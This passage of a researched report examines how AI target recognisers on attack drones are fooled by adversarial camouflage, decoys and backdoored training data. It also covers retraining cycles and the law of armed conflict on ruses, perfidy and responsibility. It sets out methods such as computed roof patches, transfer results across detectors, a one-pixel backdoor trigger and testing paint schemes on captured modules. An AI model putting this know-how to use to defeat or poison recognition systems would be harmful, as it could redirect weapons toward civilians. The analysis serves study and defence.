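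That limit doesn't exclude the 12.1 per cent that the simulation gave for views from almost directly above, and it may be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses, and if all the pairs from one pose succeed or fail together, the same calculation gives a limit of 35 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors. They cite two studies, one by Hartnett and one by Woo and Lee, as independently finding the same gap between digital and physical results, but the outdoor half of Woo and Lee's evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who presented it as a success.

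### What the camera receives from a distance

A camera averages everything that falls within one pixel. Shrestha and colleagues express the resulting limit as

ρ = R·g / s

where R is the number of coloured squares along one side of the patch, s is the length of that side and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Their patch had 256 squares along 2 metres, and one pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so ρ was about 7. Each pixel then blends roughly 50 squares into one colour. Of the 65,536 squares in the design, the camera can deliver only about 1,300 separate values.

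For a camera with a 40-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide, the numbers shrink quickly with distance:

| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels across a 2 m patch | Pixels along a 7 m truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 3 cm | 70 | 246 |
| 50 m | 6 cm | 35 | 123 |
| 100 m | 11 cm | 18 | 62 |
| 300 m | 34 cm | 6 | 21 |

At 300 metres, the truck's outline is still recognisable, but the patch covers only 36 pixels. A designer can compute a coarser pattern for that distance, but it will be less effective at close range.

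Shrestha and colleagues found that, as expected, the decal worked less well at greater distances against one of the pixel-labelling networks. In views from nearly overhead, it succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Each of these groups contained only 55 to 68 views, but the drop is too large to be chance. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29 per cent in views within 10 degrees of vertical to zero in views more than 60 degrees from vertical.

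Both trends favour an attack drone. A drone flying at 50 metres sees a truck 200 metres ahead at 76 degrees from the vertical, so a 2-metre patch on the roof appears only about half a metre deep. The drone also approaches from long range, so by the time it is close enough for the pattern to work, the recogniser may already have accepted the truck as a target and passed it to the tracker, which does not need to classify it again.

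### Painting the whole vehicle

Full-surface camouflage covers a vehicle's sides as well as its roof, which avoids the problem of viewing angle. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) build a three-dimensional model of a car out of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour (Gaussian splatting). A program can then calculate how changing the paint would alter the picture from any direction. It stores the paint's colour separately from the light falling on it, so it can test one design at noon, at dusk and in fog. It also focuses more on the combinations of angle, distance and light in which the camouflage works worst.

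They designed the paint against YOLOv3 and then tested it on other networks in a driving simulator. These are the average precision scores:

| Network | Ordinary paint | Computed paint |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| YOLOX | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| PVT | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| GLIP | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The design transfers almost perfectly to some networks and poorly to others. GLIP and DINO are foundation models, which developers train on much larger and more varied collections of images. The models themselves are also large, so a cheap drone is less likely to carry one.

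On a 1:24-scale toy car, the printed version cut YOLOv3's average precision from 0.91 to 0.28. The team took about 1,200 pictures for each design they compared, far more than Shrestha and colleagues took. They did not test a random paint scheme, but an older computed design only lowered the score to 0.83, so an odd paint job is not enough by itself. These results are much better evidence of a physical effect than any roof-patch test has produced since Du and colleagues' experiment.

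The result applies to very short distances, though. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the toy car, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real one, and the simulated views went out to 20 metres. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 20 metres in half a second. These distances suit a self-driving car, which is the application Lou and colleagues had in mind, but an attack drone normally has to find its target from much farther away.

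Other teams have also used scale models for their physical tests. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes printed patterns on another 1:24 car. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 per cent success with patterns projected onto plastic models 18 centimetres long, but the test used so few pictures that the team considered average precision unreliable. The method is geometrically sound, because a small model close to the camera can fill as many pixels as a real vehicle far away, but it leaves out haze, dust, vibration and the way full-size paint weathers and reflects the sun.

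### Heat and radar

A pattern in ordinary ink does little against a thermal camera. As *AdvDyn* (2026) explains, such patterns change the colours a surface reflects, not the infrared radiation it emits. If all the inks have the same temperature and emit infrared equally well, the pattern does not appear in the thermal image.

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) makes its pattern from two materials instead of inks. Coated polished aluminium emits about 15 per cent as much infrared radiation as an ideal surface at the same temperature, and industrial ceramic emits about 90 per cent. Side by side, they form areas that look cold and hot to an infrared camera without any power supply, and their visible colours can form a second pattern for an ordinary camera. If the whole patch warms up, both materials emit more, but the ratio between them stays the same. The program that designs the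 patch can't shift gradually from aluminium to ceramic, so it tries many arrangements, keeps the best and recombines them.

The team tested the patch in simulation. One difficulty outdoors is that a material that emits little radiation reflects a lot of it. If the vehicle's surroundings were as warm as the patch, the reflected radiation would make up for the low emission and the pattern would disappear. For the pattern to show, the aluminium has to reflect something colder, such as a clear sky.

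*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59 per cent success rate for cold patches against infrared pedestrian detectors in real-world trials. The patches use smooth, simple shapes because thermal images contain little of the fine texture that visible patterns exploit. Vehicles are a different problem because an engine can heat the surface unevenly and change the pattern during a drive.

The evidence is most limited for radar. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from many points along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and a network can classify the vehicles in it. *SAIPAS* (2025) states that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on such a system. The simulated attacks mostly add corner reflectors at computed positions around the target, so that the reflectors' echoes change the target's apparent shape.

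### Tests that are still missing

None of these experiments put a printed pattern on a full-size military vehicle. The cars in Du and colleagues' street test had smooth, clean roofs. A tank has hatches and stowed equipment, and turning its turret would break up any pattern that ran across both turret and hull. Mud would change the pattern's colours. In the desert test, dust from the Jeep blurred the patches, though it also made the Jeep harder to detect.

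The studies also test single images, while a weapon receives video. If the weapon attacks after a single detection, the pattern has to work in every frame. A pattern that hid the vehicle in 90 per cent of frames would keep it hidden for a full second of video, at 25 frames per second, only 7 per cent of the time if the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real figure would be higher. A weapon that waits for several detections in a row would be easier to hide from.

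Nobody has published a test against a recogniser from a fielded weapon. Existing studies used public networks trained on everyday, aerial or simulated images, and these networks differ so much that results for YOLOv3 don't show how a retrained YOLOv5 would perform. Specialists who hold a captured module could show it photographs of a patched truck and a truck under a plain tarpaulin, and compare the scores.

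## How long does a trick work before the recogniser is retrained?

Computing a pattern that fools a particular network takes hours of processing and usually requires a copy of that network. Russian forces have tried two much cruder methods, laying tyres on bombers and painting white stripes on trucks. Either could lower a recogniser's score until its developers collect pictures of the altered bombers or trucks and retrain it.

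### Tyres on bombers, stripes on trucks

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone (TWZ), a defence news site, guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored picture. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on a plane's wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

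Moore's remark does not confirm that the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers, although TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats it as American confirmation. In a discussion reported by DefenseScoop, a speaker named Foster called the purpose "presumed", and Moore explained how the tyres could work without giving any measurement of whether they did. Moore was also talking about software that recognises planes in general. A missile that matches pictures might need only a new reference photograph, taken after the tyres went on, and would fail again if the ground crew rearranged the tyres.

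*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks that appeared in late May 2026 with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over most of the surface, including the wheels and tyres. A Russian blogger said the paint was meant to throw off the Hornet, an American-made drone with AI-assisted targeting that Ukraine uses against supply convoys.

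No published measurement shows that the stripes have saved a truck. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said they would not prevent strikes "in any way", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he has an obvious interest in calling the stripes ineffective. One of the Russian bloggers who reported on the paint also doubted it would affect modern algorithms.

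Anyone could run a public detector on the photographs of the trucks, but none of the coverage reports such a test. It would need photographs of unpainted trucks of the same model, taken from the same distance and angle, for comparison. Combat losses would be harder to interpret. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) says that remote operators still flew battlefield drones in July, and a pilot can easily see a striped truck. Losses would be evidence only if the drone's software had found the truck, and if somebody also knew how many striped and plain trucks had used the same roads.

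### Why an unfamiliar truck can score lower

A network trained on ordinary Russian trucks probably relies on plain dark panels, dark round wheels and the edge between the cab and the cargo bed. White stripes break up the panels and wheels and add dozens of strong edges unrelated to the truck's shape. Todd Humphreys, whose Texas team spoofed the helicopter drone, says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution".

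Both parts of the score can then fall. If the estimate that the box contains an object drops from 0.95 to 0.75, and the estimate that the object is a truck from 0.92 to 0.50, the score drops from 0.87 to 0.38. That is below a threshold of 0.5. These numbers are invented, and real stripes might leave the score almost unchanged, because nobody searched for the pattern that lowers it most. (Zebra is one of the eighty classes in the public version of YOLOv5, though a military version would hardly need it.)

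Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) made the nearest measurement in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a study led by the Dutch research organisation TNO. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision across vehicle types was 86.6 out of 100 on plain vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

Branches and netting, which hide parts of the outline, lowered the detector's score the most. Multi-spectral camouflage is closer to paint because it changes the surface texture but largely keeps the shape, and the detector still scored 75.4 on it. That drop of about 11 points is only a rough guide to the effect of painted stripes. The multi-spectral pictures covered four types of vehicle and the plain ones seven, which may explain some of the difference. Most of the pictures were also close-ups from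 the ground, and the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so the drop might be smaller for a weapon that only has to recognise a truck.

Stripes also become less effective with distance. With the 40-degree camera and 640-pixel picture used in the earlier examples, a stripe 30 centimetres wide spans almost three pixels at 100 metres but less than one at 300. At 300 metres and beyond, the white and green blend together, so the truck looks paler but keeps its outline.

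The paint would also offer very little protection if heat is the main means of detection, according to Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. Sunlight can warm dark paint more than white paint, so faint stripes might appear in a thermal image on a bright day, but the engine would still be hot.

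### From the first photograph to the reloaded weapon

Retraining starts with images of the target's new appearance. Humphreys expects a classifier to need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. Ukraine is well placed to collect them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, described an archive of millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. But an existing archive doesn't include newly painted vehicles, so the speed of the response depends on new footage.

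People or software then have to mark every truck. At 30 seconds a picture, 3,000 pictures take 25 hours of work, or an afternoon for ten people. Consistency is harder to achieve than speed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the defence ministry's Avengers team wrote labelling standards so that volunteers and companies would produce compatible data. The labellers also have to be able to tell trucks from dummies. If they mark a striped dummy as a truck, the next version of the recogniser will be more likely to make the same mistake.

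Training is usually the quick part. Fine-tuning a network of YOLOv5's size on a few thousand pictures normally takes hours on one graphics card. Ukrainian developers prefer small networks partly because they can retrain them quickly.

Developers can even start before they have many photographs. Stein and colleagues used two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add camouflage to their pictures of plain vehicles. For comparison, they also covered parts of the pictures with black bars. In another version, they first tuned Qwen on a few dozen examples of real camouflage, only 14 of them multi-spectral. In each case, altered pictures made up a quarter of the new training set.

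| Altered pictures in training | Plain vehicles | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux | 87.3 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, tuned on real examples | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Training the detector on Qwen's pictures raised its overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering its score on plain vehicles. The gain was less than half of the points lost to camouflage. The detector never trained on photographs of real camouflage, and using them might raise the score further.

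The table also shows why developers have to look for new errors before they release an update. Neither editing model reproduced multi-spectral camouflage well, and the detector scored lower on it after training on their pictures. A team that checked only the overall score would have missed the drop, although part of it may be chance, because results varied by several points between training runs.

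The Avengers team keeps a set of test pictures out of training, including tanks in unusual colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. A test set for the striped trucks would also need pictures of striped things that are not trucks. Marijan warns that aggressive training on one pattern could make a recogniser flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

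Finally, the new software has to reach the weapons. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, can update all its stations remotely. The same CSIS study reports that Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of weapon. That week covers only the collecting, and recording a drone that flies past many microphones is easier than photographing a truck far behind the front. Ukrainian developers have published no comparable time for cameras. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* quotes Brave1, the government's defence innovation platform, only as saying that they are adapting.

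A drone with no modem needs its update before launch. If a technician takes five minutes per drone, updating 2,000 drones takes 167 hours, or about two working days for ten people. Finding the drones may take longer, since many will already be in crates near the front. A unit that misses the update will keep launching drones with the old recogniser.

Russia's Mushtra-E, from the drone maker Kronshtadt and a state aviation institute, is meant to shorten the whole process. It automates taking in and checking images, retraining the neural network, and sending the new version back to the drones. CSIS lists versions of the system for permanent airbases, field units and air force headquarters, which can be linked together. A field unit could in principle retrain on what its own drones filmed that morning, but no cycle time is public and nobody has confirmed that Russian forces use the system. By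 August 2025, industry observers were describing Kronshtadt as close to bankruptcy.

Mushtra-E accepts only images from the user's own aircraft, which keeps sensitive footage away from outsiders and stops an enemy from adding false files to the training data. However, the enemy can still arrange what those aircraft photograph.

### Failures that leave no picture

When the software on a drone with a data link fails to detect a striped truck, the recording shows the failure, and the drone's makers can add it to the next training set. An unsupervised drone that misses the same truck sends nothing back, so its makers may never learn that the truck was there. The V2Us recovered in late 2025 had no modem and could not have sent back any footage.

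Commanders can still count hits if another drone or a satellite is watching. Suppose that 40 drones in 100 normally hit a truck and that new paint halves this rate. After 30 flights, commanders would expect twelve hits but might see six. Chance alone would produce six or fewer less than 2 per cent of the time, so they could be fairly sure that something had changed. They would not know that the paint was responsible, because fog, jamming, decoys or emptier roads could cause the same drop.

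A better remedy is to fly a reconnaissance drone with a video link over the same roads, then run the weapon's recogniser on the footage. Every truck that a person can see and the software misses becomes a training example. This restores much of the missing feedback, but only where a link still works. The Avengers team already lets manufacturers train on footage that matches their drone's altitude and camera, which matters because a truck filmed from 1,000 metres directly above looks different from one seen by a diving drone.

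### What a captured weapon gives away

The defender often gets better feedback than the attacker, because the weapons come down on the defender's side of the front. Experts could read the unencrypted module from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. A defender can learn from its target classes what to hide and what a decoy should resemble, and from its terrain images which landmarks the drone navigates by. If the network on a captured module still runs, the defender can test photographs of trucks in ten paint schemes on it and see which scheme scores lowest.

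The defender can also test the current stripes on the newest recovered version of the weapon and repaint when they stop working. The weapon's builders may find out later than the defender whether the stripes work, because they have no pictures from their failed flights.

The CSIS study of Ukraine says that an adversary can copy hardware within weeks, but that strong encryption considerably slows copying of the software. A weapon without a link has to unlock its own software in flight, so it must carry the key on board. Builders can keep the key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails, though this protects the software better if the drone is wrecked than if it lands intact with its battery connected.

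One captured module is valuable because every copy of the software computes the same scores from the same picture. Suppose a new paint scheme has a 30 per cent chance of defeating a given recogniser. If 100 drones carry identical software, the scheme has a 30 per cent chance of working on all of them under the same conditions. If they carry five recognisers with unrelated weaknesses, its chance of defeating all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent.

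Testing in advance widens the gap between fooling one recogniser and fooling all five. A defender who tries ten unrelated schemes on one captured recogniser has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The chance that at least one of the ten works on all five recognisers is about 2 per cent.

Real recognisers are less independent than this, because tricks can transfer between networks. Ukraine's many small models provide some variety, and *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, indicates how many developers there are. But if these developers all train on the same images, one unfamiliar truck could defeat several of their models at once. Each extra model also has to be retrained and tested after every new trick.

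### Who is ahead, and for how long

Suppose developers need R days after a new look first appears to retrain the recogniser and load it onto the weapons, and the deceiver changes the look every C days. If C is longer than R, the trick works R/C of the time. With R at 10 days, changing the look every 30 days makes the trick work a third of the time, and changing it every 10 days makes it work all the time. Moore made the same point about the tyres by comparing the time it takes to throw them on a plane with the time it takes to train a model.

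An army loses much of this advantage if it paints a large fleet slowly. If it paints its trucks at a steady rate over 30 days and the enemy has retrained its recogniser by day 10, the average truck gets only 1.7 days of protection. If all the trucks appeared in stripes on the same morning, each would get 10 days. Russian bloggers posted photographs of the first painted trucks within days, which gave Ukrainian developers early warning and some training pictures.

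The developers also gain if each round of retraining makes the recogniser less dependent on paint. Training on black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, raised the detector's overall score on camouflaged vehicles by almost 6 points. A network that has seen trucks in many odd colours may rely more on their shape, and the next pattern would then have less effect. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard an endless supply of patterns would be to overcome, and nobody has measured how quickly the gains run out.

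Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to hunt for striped trucks, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The recogniser might then give a striped truck a higher score than a plain one. But the Russians could respond by repainting the trucks green and putting the stripes on plywood, which would give them a cheap and convincing decoy.

The length of the retraining cycle may not matter for a single operation. An army that needs to move one convoy past unsupervised drones can keep a pattern in reserve, test it on a captured module and paint the trucks the night before. The pattern has to work for only a few hours, and retraining after that would be too late to stop the convoy.

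## Can deception turn a weapon on civilians, and who is then responsible?

An army can deceive a weapon to hide a real target, as with the striped trucks, or to create a false one, as with a plywood tank. It could also try to make a protected person or object look like a target. A pattern on the roof of a bus, for example, might lead the recogniser to classify the bus as a tank. If the weapon then struck the bus, the side that launched it and the side that painted the pattern could each blame the other for the deaths.

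### From a plastic turtle to a bus

Hiding targets with printed patches worked in one outdoor test but much less well in controlled tests. False targets have a longer record, including US Navy trials in which noisemakers drew captured torpedoes away. But nobody has published a similar trial against a neural network on an attack drone.

Making something harmless look dangerous has worked on a small scale. In a 2017 white-box attack, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a patterned shell that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle. The classifier still scored "rifle" at around 90 per cent when the team rotated and flipped the turtle, according to Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024).

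Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, based a fictional scenario on this experiment in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024). An army, Alpha, guards an occupied town with automatic guns. Its opponent, Beta, has a market vendor hand out turtle figurines. The guns classify the figurines as rifles and kill dozens of villagers, and the outcry forces Alpha to withdraw the guns.

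Kwik's claim that this could happen today seems too confident. With the 40-degree camera from the earlier examples, a figurine 15 centimetres long spans about 13 pixels at 10 metres and just over one pixel at 100 metres. A zoom lens would record more detail, but Beta would still need a copy of the guns' network or a close substitute.

A bus roof has far more room for a pattern, but the patches that Hartnett and colleagues designed to produce false detections worked only close up and failed in all their drone footage. No published experiment has caused a detector to classify a real bus as a tank from the air.

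An enemy who can tamper with a weapon's training data can deceive it more precisely by planting a backdoor, a response that a network learns from altered training examples and gives only when a chosen trigger appears. Kwik cites an experiment in which adding a single pixel to the corner of a picture made a network classify any digit as an 8. That was a digital test, and an enemy would first have to get the altered examples into a weapon's training set.

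Using deception to move harm from one group of people to another has an older precedent. In 1944 British intelligence used double agents to send Germany false reports of where V-1 flying bombs were landing, so that the Germans would shorten the range and miss central London. Bombs that fell short could still hit homes. The V-1 could not recognise targets, so the false reports deceived the people aiming it.

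### Ruses, perfidy and precautions

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States and Israel are not. Many of its rules still bind those two states as customary law.

A ruse is a permitted deception, such as camouflage, a decoy or a false radio message. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust in legal protection, intending to betray that trust. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing anyone this way, for example by pretending to surrender and then shooting the captors. The ban on misusing the red cross emblem is stricter because it applies even if the trick fails or harms nobody, as Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains.

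An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. It must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The defender must, as far as feasible, protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, for instance by keeping military objects away from crowded places. Both sides must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations.

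The rules apply to three deceptions roughly as follows.

| Deception | Ruse or perfidy? | The side that launches the weapon | The side that deceives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy tank in an empty field | Lawful ruse | Must try to verify the target, but does no wrong by hitting plywood | Has met its duties, since no civilians are near |
| Decoy tank beside a school | Not perfidy, but a ruse must also respect the other rules | Must weigh the likely harm to the school, as it would for a real tank | Probably breaks its duties by drawing fire toward children |
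| Pattern that makes a bus read as a tank | Not perfidy, but not a lawful ruse either | Must take feasible precautions against known tricks of this kind | Breaks its duties by exposing the passengers to attack |

Lawyers could argue over whether a plywood tank is a military object that the defender has to keep away from a school, but the duty of constant care applies either way. Patterning the bus is not perfidy, because the deceiver isn't falsely claiming protection. The passengers are entitled to protection, and the pattern makes that protection ineffective.

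A pattern that makes a weapon classify a tank as an ambulance is much closer to perfidy if the tank then opens fire. But perfidy involves an adversary's "confidence", which software doesn't have. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that the rule covers only the deception of humans. He later co-wrote *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), which argues that the existing ban covers deliberate deception of a machine. In its example, robot vehicles transmit humanitarian codes so that the enemy's software doesn't fire on them, then release attack drones that kill people.

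The newer view is more convincing because of its argument about incentives. An enemy can easily exploit software that reliably spares ambulances by imitating an ambulance. If the law allowed that, armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore signs of protection.

Proving perfidy could still be difficult. Kwik imagines sunglasses that make an enemy's software classify soldiers as Red Cross staff. The designer might know only that the weapon doesn't shoot people who wear them, because the designer can't inspect the machine that assigns the label. Kwik's first instinct is that making software detect dozens of imaginary civilians on a roof does not amount to using human shields, since it puts no real civilian in danger.

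### When a countermeasure counts as an attack

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Handing out a turtle is not violent in itself. Lawyers had already faced this problem with cyber operations, and it is now widely accepted that such an operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to kill, injure or cause damage. Kwik applies the same test to countermeasures against AI and sorts them by what the deceiver wants and can foresee.

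| What the deceiver wants | One of Kwik's scenarios | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires on its own side | Tampered software takes friendly tanks for enemy ones | Yes |
| The weapon kills civilians | Villagers receive patterned bags at a market, and a gun shoots them | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | A drone swarm shoots at buses, barrels or trees while soldiers advance | If the deceiver can reasonably foresee the harm |
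| The weapon misses real targets | Soldiers wear patches that hide them | Normally no |
| The weapon makes more errors of any kind | A gun guarding convoys becomes unreliable in towns | If the deceiver can reasonably foresee the harm |

Any deceiver must take constant care to spare civilians. If the deception counts as an attack, the deceiver must also weigh civilian deaths against the military gain, check what the weapon will hit and reduce the danger, for example by using a backdoor's trigger only when few civilians are nearby.

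Kwik does not consider an enemy's tampering with a weapon to be an attack if the harm is too remote to foresee, as when the weapon's owner will use it next month in a place and manner still undecided. A deception that makes a weapon detect tanks that aren't there is also far less dangerous in open country than in a town.

His main reason is that the weapon's owner often can't detect the pattern before it takes effect. If only the owner has an attacker's duties, perhaps no one who could prevent the harm would be obliged to weigh it. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, is narrower. Under it, an interfering party is responsible as an attacker if it chooses the weapon's target or intends indiscriminate strikes. A party that merely foresees such strikes may breach its duty of care, but does not become the attacker.

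Kwik limits his argument to countermeasures designed for AI, but a plywood tank could meet the same test. Its builder can foresee that a drone will blow up on it, and a drone is enemy property. Calling the decoy an attack would have no practical effect in an empty field, where there are no civilians to consider. If the decoy stood beside a school, the builder would have to weigh the children's lives against the value of diverting one drone, and would almost certainly have to move it.

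### The case for blaming whoever fired

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, takes the contrary view in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He argues that merely deflecting a weapon is not a violent act, so the state that fired it remains the attacker. He sees a strong argument, however, that a defender who takes complete control of the weapon and uses it to kill has become the attacker. Boothby calls these thoughts preliminary and expects many cases between the two to be difficult.

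*Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), by Maxime Nijs of Ghent University, considers a case in which Beta sends satellite-guided drones toward Alpha's military headquarters, Alpha jams them, and one hits a block of flats. In Boothby's view, Beta remains the attacker throughout. Nijs counts the jamming as an attack by Alpha too, because Alpha could expect drones to crash. The drones are a lawful target, but Alpha has to weigh the danger to residents and consider other defences, such as shooting the drones down.

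CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes a case in which a state diverts an incoming missile within its own territory, knowing that it will hit civilians there, so that it can accuse the enemy of a war crime. The analysis concludes that this is not an attack, because an attack has to be "against the adversary", but that it clearly violates the victims' right to life under human rights law. If the state sends the missile back to a civilian neighbourhood in the enemy's country, the analysis treats the diversion as an attack. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) also treats sending a missile back at the adversary as an attack.

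On this reading, an army that painted the pattern on a bus full of enemy civilians would be attacking them, but if the passengers were its own citizens, it would be violating their human rights instead. Kwik's test is simpler because it gives the same answer in both cases, but it fits less easily with the words "against the adversary".

### What governments have said

Governments have mostly addressed these questions in response to individual incidents. In May 2026, after three stray Ukrainian drones entered Latvia and one exploded at a fuel depot, Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires and delivered a formal protest. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* argues that Russia breached Latvia's sovereignty whether or not it meant to divert the drones. By May, the incidents in March should have alerted Russian operators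 to the risk of diverting drones. The article mentions the possibility that onboard AI mistook the Latvian depot for a similar Russian one, but gives no evidence that the drones carried such software.

JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) describes a similar case at the port of Constanța, where Ukraine acknowledged that a stray sea drone was its own and blamed Russian jamming. These disputes concern what a state owes to countries outside the war and don't settle whether the jammer or the launcher is the attacker under Additional Protocol I.

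Governments also disagree about what makes a cyber operation an attack. Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, according to CCDCOE. France, Germany, Japan and others, as well as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), say that disabling an object can be enough. If that wider view applied to adversarial patterns, a patch that left a weapon unable to find soldiers might be an attack, and the same reasoning would seem to cover a camouflage net.

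Humanitarian law has no explicit rules for weapons that incorporate AI, so the general rules apply (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and that developers should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) suggests treating such a weapon's conduct like that of a state organ, which would make the state that fields the weapon responsible for it.

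In a 2024 report marking the 75th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC warned that some states treat precautions as a policy option instead of a legal duty. It also said that without new legal limits, autonomous weapons would, in extreme cases, use force "with little restraint".

### After launch, only the deceiver can act

Suppose a drone with no link to an operator is already flying towards a town, where the defender has painted a bus with a pattern that the drone will recognise as a target. If the drone's makers could not have known about the pattern, the launching side may have taken every feasible precaution. Kwik would call painting the bus an attack. Boothby might agree, since he limits his argument to weapons that the defender does not direct at another target. However, painting a bus gives the defender far less control than steering the drone would.

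Kwik and Boothby differ more clearly over the decoy beside the school, if its builder wants only to waste the drone. Kwik's test would make the builder an attacker because the danger to the children is obvious. On Boothby's view, only the launching side is an attacker, but it can no longer cancel the attack, while the builder can still remove the decoy. Similarly, someone spoofing the drone's position can switch off the transmitter before the displaced attack zone reaches a village. The deceiver's ability to prevent the harm is a good reason to give them an attacker's duties.

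A defender's use of deception is not a good reason to relieve the launching side of its duties to civilians. Nijs concludes that an attacker, Beta, need not count the harm caused by its opponent Alpha's jamming when weighing its own attack, because that harm belongs to Alpha's attack. Applying this reasoning to deception would reward an army for launching weapons it can't recall at an enemy known to use decoys. Kwik avoids that result by keeping both sides under a duty of care, though he holds the weapon's owner responsible only for tricks it could foresee and identify.

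### Launching into known decoys

A commander who knows that decoys are common may still launch an unsupervised weapon where the search area contains only soldiers, vehicles and decoys, because a mistake there wastes only a drone. Ukraine reportedly sent out ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar. That launch could be defended only on this ground, and only if somebody had made sure that no civilians remained in the area. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, Sari asks whether the incident tests the law of armed conflict.

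The earlier search model shows how quickly false targets weaken the case for launching a drone in a town. With five false targets expected, the drone with the poorer recogniser attacked the real target 22 per cent of the time and a false one 78 per cent. Suppose that one false target in five is a bus and the others are decoys, all equally likely to fool the software. The drone then has a 16 per cent chance of attacking a bus. With the better recogniser, it has a 5 per cent chance of attacking a bus and a 71 per cent chance of attacking the real target.

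The law forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, though it sets no numerical limit. Kwik says releasing badly compromised weapons could break this rule. Nijs thinks failing to protect a weapon against known interference might break it too. He adds that known countermeasures reduce the gain a commander can expect from an attack, and therefore the civilian harm that gain can justify.

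A commander might reduce the danger by searching a smaller area or waiting until the roads are empty. If a supervised weapon could do the same job with less risk to civilians, the duty to choose feasible means is a reason to use it. The commander could argue that jamming would cut the link before the operator saw the target. That may be true on a particular day, and the commander's legal duty depends on the weapons actually available. A government that bought only drones without links has a weaker excuse.

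## Does a person watching the video catch the deception?

People catch some deceptions but miss many. The earlier calculations assumed that an operator rejects half of the decoys that fool the recogniser, but nobody has measured that share for a real weapon. In combat, people have bombed dummies from aircraft and flown drones into them by video. People in experiments have also abandoned correct answers because a machine disagreed. The combat cases are hard to interpret because an attacker may suspect that a target is a dummy and still think it worth attacking.

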